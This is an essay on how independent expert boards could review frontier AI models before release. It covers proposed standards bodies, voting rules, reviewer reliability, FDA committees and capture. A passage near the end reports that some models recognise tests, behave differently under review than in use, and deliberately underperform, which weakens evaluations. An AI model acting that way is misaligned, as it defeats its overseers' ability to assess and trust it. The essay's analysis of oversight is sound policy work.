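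The voting rules determine how many votes a decision needs. On a ten-member board, a majority of all members is six votes, but a majority of those present is only four if seven attend. A board also needs a quorum (the minimum number who must take part), rules on abstention, and a way to call an urgent meeting. Schuett and colleagues point out that a high quorum or a demanding majority can bias a board towards inaction, and that a board that can meet urgently only at the company's request may be unable to deal with an emergency. The founders must also decide whether anyone can override the board. Schuett and colleagues mention the option of letting the company's directors do so by the same majority as the board had reached.

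The three researchers think unpaid service is reasonable only for part-time or light-touch boards. A board that reviews frontier models also needs technical staff and enough computing power to run its own tests, so it costs much more than a committee that reads reports.

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, put forward the most influential recent plan for an outside board on 14 July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that the United States establish a standards body, either as a public-private partnership under federal oversight or as a self-regulatory organisation. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body, funded by an industry, that makes and enforces rules for that industry under a public agency's supervision. Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which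 oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

The standards body would first define frontier models by setting a threshold on a group of benchmarks and updating it as models improved. Any company whose model passed the threshold would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage these labs to publish technical details of their models, keep their systems secure, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. Models below the threshold, such as those of most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

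The body would then test frontier models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security was at stake. Tests of AI agents could look for deception and attempts to get round safeguards. Other tests could check whether a model marks its images as AI-generated and whether people can read its reasoning. Hassabis suggests revising the tests every quarter at first. The labs would initially help design the tests, but the body should eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that no lab could train a model to do well on them.

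Labs would begin by sharing models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", passing it could become a condition of deploying a frontier model in the US market, wherever the developer was based and whether or not the weights were open. The standards body would then have the power to approve models, at least for the US market. Labs would also work with the body on critical vulnerabilities found after release. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

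Hassabis proposed that labs hand over their models "up to" 30 days before release, which sets a maximum. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, instead described the period as at least 30 days. A lab that handed over its model two days before launch would still meet Hassabis's wording, though the testers could do very little in that time.

Hassabis says much less about the board than about the tests. In his essay, the board "includes independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives", and the industry would probably provide most of the money. That would allow company representatives to hold most of the seats. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he told a reporter that he wanted a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, and other eminent experts, with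 seats for industry and government as well. The essay mentions neither the independent majority nor the government seats, so anyone who adopted its text alone would leave out what may be the most important safeguard against control by the labs.

It is also unclear whether the board itself would vote on each model or, like the directors of many regulators, oversee a professional staff who ran the tests and announced the results. Turing Award winners could reasonably supervise a testing organisation part-time, but deciding on every frontier model within a month would probably take much more of their time.

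The plan had unusually broad support. Kahn lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who endorsed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was more critical. He accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a precise roadmap to a mandatory one, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

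Bengio's criticism is strong, because the essay gives no date for the change and names no one to decide when the tests have become effective and robust. The omission is common. In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared five proposals by asking why, what, who and how to govern, but left out when, because the proposals rarely discussed the order in which their measures would take effect.

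Other heads of AI companies also had plans for an outside body that summer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* contrasted Hassabis's plan with Dario Amodei's proposal for a federal agency that could block releases and Altman's for an international forum led by the United States. Altman compares the forum to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The forum would certify safety standards, countries and companies, and only countries and companies that complied could expect access to frontier models and markets.

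### From a Treasury plan to an industry authority

Within a week of the essay, the press reported a similar plan inside the Trump administration. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Under the proposal, financial firms that were worried about cyberattacks would set safety standards jointly with the AI companies. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the proposal, but the president had not yet seen it.

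The SEC has no particular expertise in AI. Kahn explains the choice by noting that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. The report left open how the new regulator would be funded, which assessments it would require and what the SEC would do.

The federal plan then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the same report, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more.

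On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

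SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit independent auditors. It would also spell out what companies must do to keep the safety promises they have already made. This work could be useful because auditors have no common standard to apply, and 李 reports that some members of the group planning SAFA doubt that CAISI, the government's testing centre, has the resources for all the testing that frontier models need. The group had not agreed on whether SAFA should test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI.

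The companies had made more progress on who might run SAFA. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that they had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to be chief executive, and had also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. According to 李, other names under discussion included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and two possible scientific advisers, Beth Barnes of the testing organisation METR and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The companies had not formally approached some of the people on the list. The reports do not describe how SAFA's leaders would be dismissed or their successors appointed.

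The industry version also treats outsiders differently from Hassabis's plan. He wanted federal oversight and seats for open-source developers. SAFA would have no government supervisor, and most open-source developers, along with Meta, were expected to fall outside the first round of assessments. If their models later reached the threshold, these companies and developers could have to meet standards that their competitors had written. Some people in the industry told The Information that SAFA might become a barrier to entry. Meta opposes the whole idea and argues each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products.

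Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing, not a regulator that the White House controls. SAFA would be independent of the White House but not of the companies whose models it judged, since they would have founded it and picked its leaders.

SAFA does not appear to have opened by early December 2026, and its enforcement powers remain undefined. The administration has meanwhile concentrated on the voluntary White House Accord, which creates no outside board and relies on auditors and directors that each company chooses. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that such voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. The Accord could therefore matter in a later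 lawsuit.

### Boards in legislation

California came close to creating a public board in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models. The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, with state Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each have appointed two more.

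A state agency would have written regulations every year, for instance to update the definition of a covered model and set requirements for auditors, and the regulations could have taken effect only with the board's approval. The board would thus have decided which developers the law covered and how auditors should examine them, but it would not have voted on individual models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, has no such board.

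The two bills that Newsom signed in September 2026 rely on private reviewers. Verification organisations under SB 813 assess the safety of models. Auditors registered under AB 1405 check compliance with state law and must meet standards of independence, transparency and integrity. Their finding that a company has obeyed the law does not necessarily mean that its model is safe.

A system with several verifiers would depend less on one group's judgement than a single board would. But a developer might take a model that one verifier had criticised to another, unless the rules prevented it. As Random Lengths News reported, Newsom ordered state agencies to fast-track both laws, and the recommendations his administration published in November would make independent verification compulsory and let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors. If the legislature agreed, California would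 have outside reviewers with guaranteed work and a state authority able to act on their findings, but developers would still not need a panel's consent for each release.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed two designs. Their September 2023 framework called for an independent oversight body to license and audit developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. It required strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff but did not specify how its leaders would be appointed. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, would instead have the Department of Energy run a compulsory testing programme. A developer that refused to take part could not deploy an advanced system and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department already has laboratories and staff with security clearances, which a new board would take years to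 acquire.

Any such bill would struggle to get enough votes in the Congress that takes office in January 2027. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which 80,000 Hours, a group that wants stronger AI regulation, thinks is probably achievable. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting are among the measures that might attract such majorities, but both are much more modest than requiring a board's approval.

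Under the European Union's AI Act, which is already law, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who must have up-to-date knowledge of AI and no ties to the developers. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk, they can send the Commission a "qualified alert" with their reasons. The Commission may act on the alert but does not have to, and the panel cannot restrict a model itself.

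### What the plans leave open

The table compares the plans that involve a board, panel or similar body. "Not stated" means the proposal or statute does not settle the point. The Treasury plan and SAFA are known only through the press, so their missing details are marked "not reported" instead.

| Plan | Members | Who appoints them | What the body would decide | Voting rule | Deadline | Publication of reasons | Appeal |
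|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Independent technical experts and open-source representatives, among others | Not stated | Test protocols; later, whether a model may enter the US market | Not stated | Labs share models up to 30 days before release; none stated for a decision | Not stated | Not stated |
| Treasury plan | Not reported | Not reported | Safety vetting, of a kind not yet settled | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
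| SAFA | Only possible leaders and advisers reported | Founding companies are seeking the first leaders | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hawley-Blumenthal framework (2023) | Not stated | Not stated | Licences for developers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Nine, with five seats reserved for named fields | Governor, Assembly Speaker and Senate Rules Committee | Whether to approve state regulations | Not stated | Regulations due by January 2027, then yearly | Not stated | Not stated |
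| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 independent AI experts | European Commission | Whether to alert the Commission | Left to implementing rules | Not stated in the Act | Alert must contain reasons; publication not stated | Not stated for alerts |

The two bodies with clear appointment rules, SB 1047's board and the EU panel, have no power over individual models. Hassabis's body and the Hawley-Blumenthal licensing body could keep a company's models off the market, but neither proposal specifies who would appoint the people in charge. One reason for the difference is that SB 1047 and the AI Act are legal texts, while the other two proposals are an essay and a short outline. Another is that people agree more easily that a board needs good scientists than on who should choose them.

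The detailed plans are a limited guide for a board with approval power. SB 1047's board could take months over a regulation, and the EU panel can decline to send an alert without delaying anything. A board that approves releases would have to decide under pressure from a company's launch date, and either decision could have serious consequences.

The missing rules on giving reasons and hearing appeals are awkward for Hassabis, who told Axios that the government's improvised restrictions on Anthropic's models in June had been "a bit of a wake-up call". Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. A standards body with published tests would be an improvement, because companies would know in advance what their models had to pass. But under the essay's proposal, a company whose model failed would have no right to an explanation or an appeal.

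The same votes can produce different outcomes under different voting rules. Suppose a board has nine members. Two withdraw because they hold shares in the developer, and one is ill. Of the remaining six, four vote to refuse approval and two vote to grant it. If a decision requires a majority of those present, the board refuses the model. If it requires a majority of all nine members, either decision needs five votes, so the board can neither refuse nor approve the model. The outcome then depends on the default rule. If the law presumes consent at the deadline, the developer can release the model despite the majority vote against it.

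If the votes were reversed, with four members in favour and two against, a board that needs five votes would still reach no decision, and if the rules then required the model to wait, two members would have blocked it. Counting only the members who are present and free of conflicts would avoid both results, but it would let four people decide for a board of nine. A quorum of seven would prevent that, but the six voting members in this case could not hold a valid meeting unless the board could call on substitutes. The founders would have to choose between these rules before the first contested model arrived, because by then everyone would know which rule favoured which side.

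## How reliably small expert groups decide

A voting rule determines which side of a divided board wins, but that side can still be wrong. The usual reason for giving a decision to several experts instead of one is that their individual mistakes should cancel out. This happens only under certain conditions, which a board reviewing AI models would only partly meet.

### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, gave this idea an exact form in 1785. Suppose a group chooses between two answers, one of them correct, by majority vote. Each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are statistically independent, so learning that one member is wrong gives no clue about the others. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows from one odd number to the next, and its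 chance of being right approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the votes to tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth.

If each of n members is right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. Take a board of five whose members each err 30 per cent of the time. The chance that exactly three are right is 0.309, that exactly four are right 0.360, and that all five are right 0.168. Together these make 0.837, so the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for one member alone. A board of nine would reach 90 per cent.

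The assumption of equal ability matters because boards often reserve seats for people chosen for reasons other than technical skill. Three experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time reach the correct majority decision in about 90 per cent of cases. If two members who are right only 55 per cent of the time join them, the figure drops to 85 per cent. The newcomers might still be worth including if they raise questions that the experts missed, which this calculation leaves out.

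The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer before the vote. Whether a model can help an amateur grow a dangerous virus is such a question, even if nobody knows the answer yet. But deciding whether the benefits of a release justify a known risk depends partly on values, and skill in testing models does not settle whose values should count.

### Which mistakes a voting rule makes

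Majority voting gives equal weight to the two mistakes a board can make: approving a model it should reject and rejecting one it should approve. If the same five-member board required more or fewer votes for approval, how often it made each mistake would change greatly.

| Votes needed to approve | Chance of approving a dangerous model | Chance of refusing a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 83% | 0.2% |
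| 2 of 5 | 47% | 3% |
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 47% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 83% |

If approval must be unanimous, the board approves a dangerous model only when all five members err, which happens about once in 400 cases. But it also refuses about 83 per cent of safe models, because a single mistaken member is enough to block one. Changing the voting rule can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the board needs better members, more members, or better evidence.

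The best voting rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If ten in every hundred models are dangerous, requiring unanimity instead of a majority would stop between one and two more dangerous models but also refuse about 60 more safe ones. That is worthwhile only if one dangerous release does more harm than about 37 mistaken refusals. Releasing a model that could help start a pandemic might easily do that much harm, while releasing one that made online fraud slightly cheaper would not. A board could therefore reasonably use a stricter voting rule for biological weapons than for lesser hazards. Its members might prefer strict rules regardless of this calculation if they expect more blame for a disaster than for a delay.

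Unanimity may also protect the public less than the table suggests. A member's vote to refuse changes the outcome only if the other four vote to approve. Suppose the model was equally likely to be safe or dangerous before the review, and the other four voted honestly. Weighing their four approvals against the one member's doubts gives odds of about 13 to 1 that the model is safe. A doubter who reasons this way might vote to approve, and the board would lose the warning that the unanimity rule was meant to preserve.

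### When every member relies on the same test

Members can make the same mistake without influencing one another. They may have read the same report or trained in the same discipline, and the Stanford Encyclopedia lists both among the common causes that make votes go right or wrong together. A secret ballot stops members from copying each other's votes, but it doesn't correct for an error in a report they have all read.

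Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out how shared evidence changes Condorcet's result. In their model, the facts of a case influence the evidence, and the jurors see only the evidence. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 100%. They argue that many expert panels are in the same position as these jurors.

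Suppose a board relies on a single test that misses a hazard in 10 per cent of dangerous models, and each member misreads the result 30 per cent of the time. A majority of five members would correctly identify a dangerous model about 77 per cent of the time. With 101 members, the majority would hardly ever misread the result, and the figure would rise to 90 per cent. Adding more members would not raise it further, because the remaining errors come from the test.

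Adding a second test would help a board more than adding another hundred members. If each test missed 10 per cent of dangerous models, but for unrelated reasons, both would miss the same model only 1 per cent of the time. The improvement would be smaller if the tests had similar weaknesses, and the second test would add false alarms. Even so, a board with a limited budget should usually pay for a different kind of evidence before it pays for another member.

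Discussion lets members pool what they know, but it can also spread one confident person's mistake to the rest. A change at the FDA gives some evidence on how to get the benefit without the harm. The agency asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult drug and medical device applications. Until 2007 committee members voted aloud, one after another, so later voters knew how earlier ones had voted. Since then they have voted simultaneously and explained their votes afterwards.

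*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares the transcripts of 563 committee meetings held between 1999 and 2016. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45 to 26 per cent after the change. Members also covered a wider range of topics before voting, asked each other more questions and shared the speaking time more evenly. The broader discussion accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity, so a decline in members copying one another does not explain all of it.

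The advice may have improved as well. Among drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved, companies or regulators later withdrew 6 of the 70 reviewed under the old procedure and 5 of the 145 reviewed under the new one for reasons of safety or effectiveness. The committees had not become stricter, since they recommended 67 per cent of drugs before the change and 72 per cent after it. But the numbers are small, every committee changed its procedure at about the same time, and the older drugs had been on the market longer, so problems had more time to emerge. The study is therefore a weak basis for predicting how many errors an AI board would avoid, but it is reason enough to have members vote simultaneously, since this requires no extra resources.

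### Several boards, or several vetoes

If several bodies can each approve a model, the most optimistic one decides. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When each of several well-meaning people can take an action alone, the group will take it too often, because only one member has to overestimate the benefits. One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have imported them and had not, but in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, because he believed a few could do little harm.

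In one mathematical model, each person estimates the value of an action as its true value plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the typical error (the standard deviation) is 1, one person alone would wrongly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent, even though nobody is selfish or biased.

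If several developers can build equally dangerous models, the public's safety depends on the judgement of the least worried developer, even without commercial pressure. This is a reason to have a review board, but a system with several competing reviewers can have the same problem. California's SB 813, for example, might allow a developer to choose among several verifiers. If there are four, each a five-member panel that approves a dangerous model 16 per cent of the time, and the developer can keep applying until one approves, the model gets through 51 per cent of the time, assuming the panels' errors are independent.

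Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each decision-maker should allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic in the group. In one version of their model, a person acting alone should go ahead if they estimate the action's value to be above zero, but each of four people should go ahead only if their estimate is above 1. A verifier could apply the same caution only if it knew that others had already reviewed the AI model, so a law that allowed several verifiers should require developers to disclose earlier applications and refusals.

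The other remedy is to give the decision to one body. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas point out that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the group's bias towards acting. It would also leave everyone exposed to that person's mistakes. A single review board has the same advantage and drawback, though it would presumably have better judgement than someone chosen arbitrarily.

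The opposite problem arises when any one body can refuse. The paper's example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If four boards had to consent to a release, and each wrongly refused a safe model 16 per cent of the time, about half of all safe models would be refused. If a company hosts the model, countries can avoid this by each controlling only their own market. With open weights, the most permissive country in effect decides for the others, so national boards would be too permissive as a group even if each was careful.

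Both calculations overstate the danger if the reviewers rely on the same test. Four verifiers with identical evidence will mostly reach the same verdict, even when it is wrong. Such agreement makes a majority vote less reliable, but it also means that a rejected developer gains little by trying another verifier.

Not everyone accepts that acting alone is a problem. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, notes that the original paper concedes history does not clearly support deferring to the group. The mathematical model assumes that people are as likely to err by being too cautious as by being too bold. When a whole profession is mistaken, a person who ignores its view may benefit everyone, as whistleblowers sometimes do. A board therefore needs some way for a lone dissenter to make it reconsider a decision, which is a smaller power than approving or blocking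 an AI model alone.

### When two panels judge the same case

The jury theorem cannot show how accurate real experts are. Researchers can rarely measure their accuracy directly, because nobody knows the right answer in advance, but they can give the same case to two panels and check whether the verdicts match.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice had two committees separately review the same submitted papers. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014, as the conference's programme chairs, and reported it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees reviewed 166 papers and disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them, or 26 per cent. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common.

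The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times larger. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that they randomly chose 10 per cent of submissions for a second review without telling the reviewers. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on about 35 per cent. One committee would have rejected roughly half the papers that the other accepted. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite verdicts.

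Some of this disagreement was over papers that could reasonably have gone either way. The rate of disagreement falls to 16 per cent if verdicts that the committees marked as borderline count as agreements. The committees also had to judge originality and interest, on which people's tastes differ. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for how generous each reviewer was, about half the variation in reviewers' scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

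The experiments are relevant to AI because a board would recruit some of its members from the same profession as the reviewers. But the reviewers were unpaid volunteers choosing the best papers for a selective conference, while a model board would have test results, more time for each case and no limit on how many models it could approve. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees judging papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

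Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting good ones. Among accepted papers, the reviewers' scores bore no relation to how often other researchers later cited the work, but among rejected papers, those with higher scores tended to have more influence. This is mildly encouraging for safety review, because a safety board's work is closer to finding serious faults than to choosing the best. A board would still have to decide which faults were serious enough to refuse approval, and in 2021 two pairs of committees disagreed about whether a flaw in a paper was fatal.

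Reviewers of research grants agree even less. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

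The same team measured how discussion affected agreement on scores, using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. According to slides by Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Panel members had persuaded one another without moving closer to what another panel would decide. Observers of a review board might easily mistake such consensus for accuracy.

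The experiment was limited to applications that the NIH eventually funded, some at once and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. The reviewers were separating good proposals from excellent ones, and they would presumably have agreed more often if some had been hopeless. Members of an AI board might also agree more readily on a model that was plainly harmless or plainly dangerous. A company would most want to know that another panel would have reached the same verdict in the difficult cases between those extremes.

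Choosing better experts may not be enough to make reviewers agree. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* found that pairs of reviewers with more expertise agreed on whether an application deserved funding no more often than pairs with less. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) used 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to test many possible influences on agreement, including reviewers' experience and expertise. Most of the effects were small.

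A more promising remedy is for a board to decide before the tests which results would lead to a refusal, as under Salvador's licensing plan. This could avoid some of the disagreement seen among NIH reviewers. One of the researchers told Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that each reviewer was consistent, but that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

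Institutional review boards for research on human subjects are the closest existing model for a panel with a veto. When a medical study runs at several hospitals, separate boards have often asked for different changes to the same plan. US federal rules now generally require a single board for federally funded studies of this kind, which prevents contradictory demands but does not show which were right. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment found a similar inconsistency in a simpler task, in which reviewers could flag papers for ethical concerns. Among the papers that two groups of committees both reviewed, one group flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. The organisers blamed uncertainty about what reviewers should flag, so clearer instructions might have helped.

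### What the FDA does with its experts' advice

The FDA's advisory committees are a better comparison for AI review boards than a conference is, because they judge products whose failure can kill people. They are larger than most proposed AI boards. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports a median of 15 members at a meeting, about half of them temporary.

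Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, compared committees' votes with the agency's final actions for all 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 where this was possible. The FDA departed from the committee's advice 22 per cent of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was more restrictive than the committee. It departed more often when the committee was divided, which suggests that a close vote is a useful sign of how uncertain the evidence is. Members' declared conflicts of interest had no measurable association with these disagreements.

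In the best-known disagreement, the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, in 2021 after its advisory committee had voted almost unanimously against it (*More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*, 2023). The committee had considered whether the trials showed that the drug slowed patients' decline. The agency instead relied on evidence that the drug removed a protein from the brain, which it thought was reasonably likely to help patients. The experts and the officials were partly answering different questions. An AI board could face the same difficulty if it had to decide whether a model was "safe" and nobody had specified for whom or compared with what.

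*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*, a later study covering 2010 to 2021, found that the FDA more often approved a drug after a negative vote than refused one after a positive vote. This appears to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the agency was usually the stricter side. The two studies cover different years and count different kinds of decision, so neither establishes a fixed rule about which side is more cautious.

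Both studies found that the FDA usually follows its committees' advice, but that does not show the advice is right. As the later study notes, the committee may have convinced the officials, predicted what they would do anyway, or had members whom the officials expected to agree with them. The FDA's own staff also study applications in detail and can catch a committee's mistakes. A board with the final say on AI models would have no such check unless its founders created one. The FDA's record is better evidence for using outside experts as advisers than for letting them make the final decision.

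### Judging AI models in 2026

All these panels had evidence that their professions had spent decades learning to interpret. AI reviewers lack this advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose authors include former AI officials from the National Security Agency and the government's standards institute, warns that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. It cites tests that have become too easy, results reported without margins of error, and certificates that go out of date when a system changes.

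A test becomes saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. It can then no longer show whether a new model is slightly or much more capable than the last one. Reviewers can write harder tests, but these take time to check, and a board would have no earlier results to compare a new model's score with.

A reassuring result can look stronger than it is when it is reported without a margin of error. Suppose evaluators ask a model to break into a secure system 50 times and it fails every time. A model that succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts would still fail all 50 about 60 per cent of the time. An attacker who could make 500 attempts with that model would almost certainly succeed at least once. If a board were told only that "the model failed the test", all its members would overlook this risk.

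Some models also recognise when they are being tested. Developers and outside evaluators have found remarks in models' written reasoning that a task looks artificial. Such a model might follow its instructions during the review but ignore them in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly on a task it could perform. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, retrain a copy of the model to bring out hidden abilities, or examine its internal workings for signs of concealment. None of these methods is yet reliable enough to rule the problem out. The problem is worse than random error because one model may deceive evaluators across several tests that seem independent.

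Short deadlines, such as the 30-day maximum in Hassabis's plan, add to the difficulty. NeurIPS took four months to review its papers in 2021, and although there were more than 9,000 of them, its reviewers didn't have to check whether authors were hiding something. Under time pressure, a board would probably rely on the developer's own tests or on the few tests it could run quickly, which would leave its members with even less independent evidence.

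Experts have also been poor at predicting what the next models will do. In 2021 forecasters in a contest organised by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expected the best AI system to score about 13 per cent on competition mathematics problems by mid-2022. The actual score was 50 per cent. Experience with earlier models usually helps reviewers, but it can mislead the whole profession when a new model is unlike its predecessors.

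When each member is more likely to be wrong than right, the jury theorem implies that a larger group will decide less accurately. If each member has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority of five is right about 32 per cent of the time and a majority of nine about 27 per cent. Adding more experts with the same background would then make the board more confident and less accurate. The board would do better to include people who expect different things from AI and to have each member write down a judgement, with reasons, before the discussion begins.

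A board would learn of its own mistakes slowly. It might review only a few dozen models a year, and if it refused a safe one, the mistake might never be discovered. Even if every mistaken approval soon caused visible harm, the board would need about 60 approvals without an accident to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one in 20 was a mistake. It could find inconsistencies sooner by sending some models to a second panel that did not know the first panel's verdict, as NeurIPS has done with papers.

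## Independence from the companies under review

Sending some models to a second panel would show whether panels reach consistent decisions, but it would reveal very little if the company under review had picked both panels. Both might lean towards approval, and their agreement would then look like evidence that they had judged the model correctly.

Independence here means a board's freedom from control by anyone with a stake in its decisions. A company can gain control in several ways, which suggest four tests:

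1. Who appoints the members, and who chooses their successors?
2. Who can dismiss them, decline to renew their terms, reduce the board's powers or abolish it?
3. Who pays the members and their staff, and can the payer cut the money after a decision it dislikes?
4. Who decides what the board sees and what it may publish?

Failing one test of independence can make passing the others useless. For example, members whose jobs and budget are secure will still approve a dangerous model if the company withholds the results that show the danger.

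### Capture, corruption and honest agreement

A regulator is captured when its decisions steadily shift towards the interests of those it regulates. This can happen without anybody breaking the law or noticing, whereas corruption is a crime in which someone takes a personal benefit for a decision, such as a payment for a vote, and a prosecutor can look for the payment. An AI board could be captured if its members hope to work for a developer later, or if they hear about each model only from the people who built it. After enough years among engineers, they might also come to see a month's delay as a serious harm and a small risk of catastrophe as normal.

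A board may also side with a company because the company is right. Approving a safe model is the correct decision, however much money it makes for the developer. A board that has approved all 20 models it reviewed may therefore be captured, or the models may all have been safe. It is more informative to check whether the board treats similar evidence from different companies alike, and whether members with ties to a developer vote differently from those without. It also helps to know whether any of the board's decisions has cost a company a lot of money. Very few of the boards that technology companies have created for themselves can point to such a decision.

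### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Of the current boards at AI companies, OpenAI's committee has the strongest formal power over releases. The first version, formed in 2024, included Sam Altman and could only make recommendations. That September OpenAI replaced it with a committee that did not include him and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

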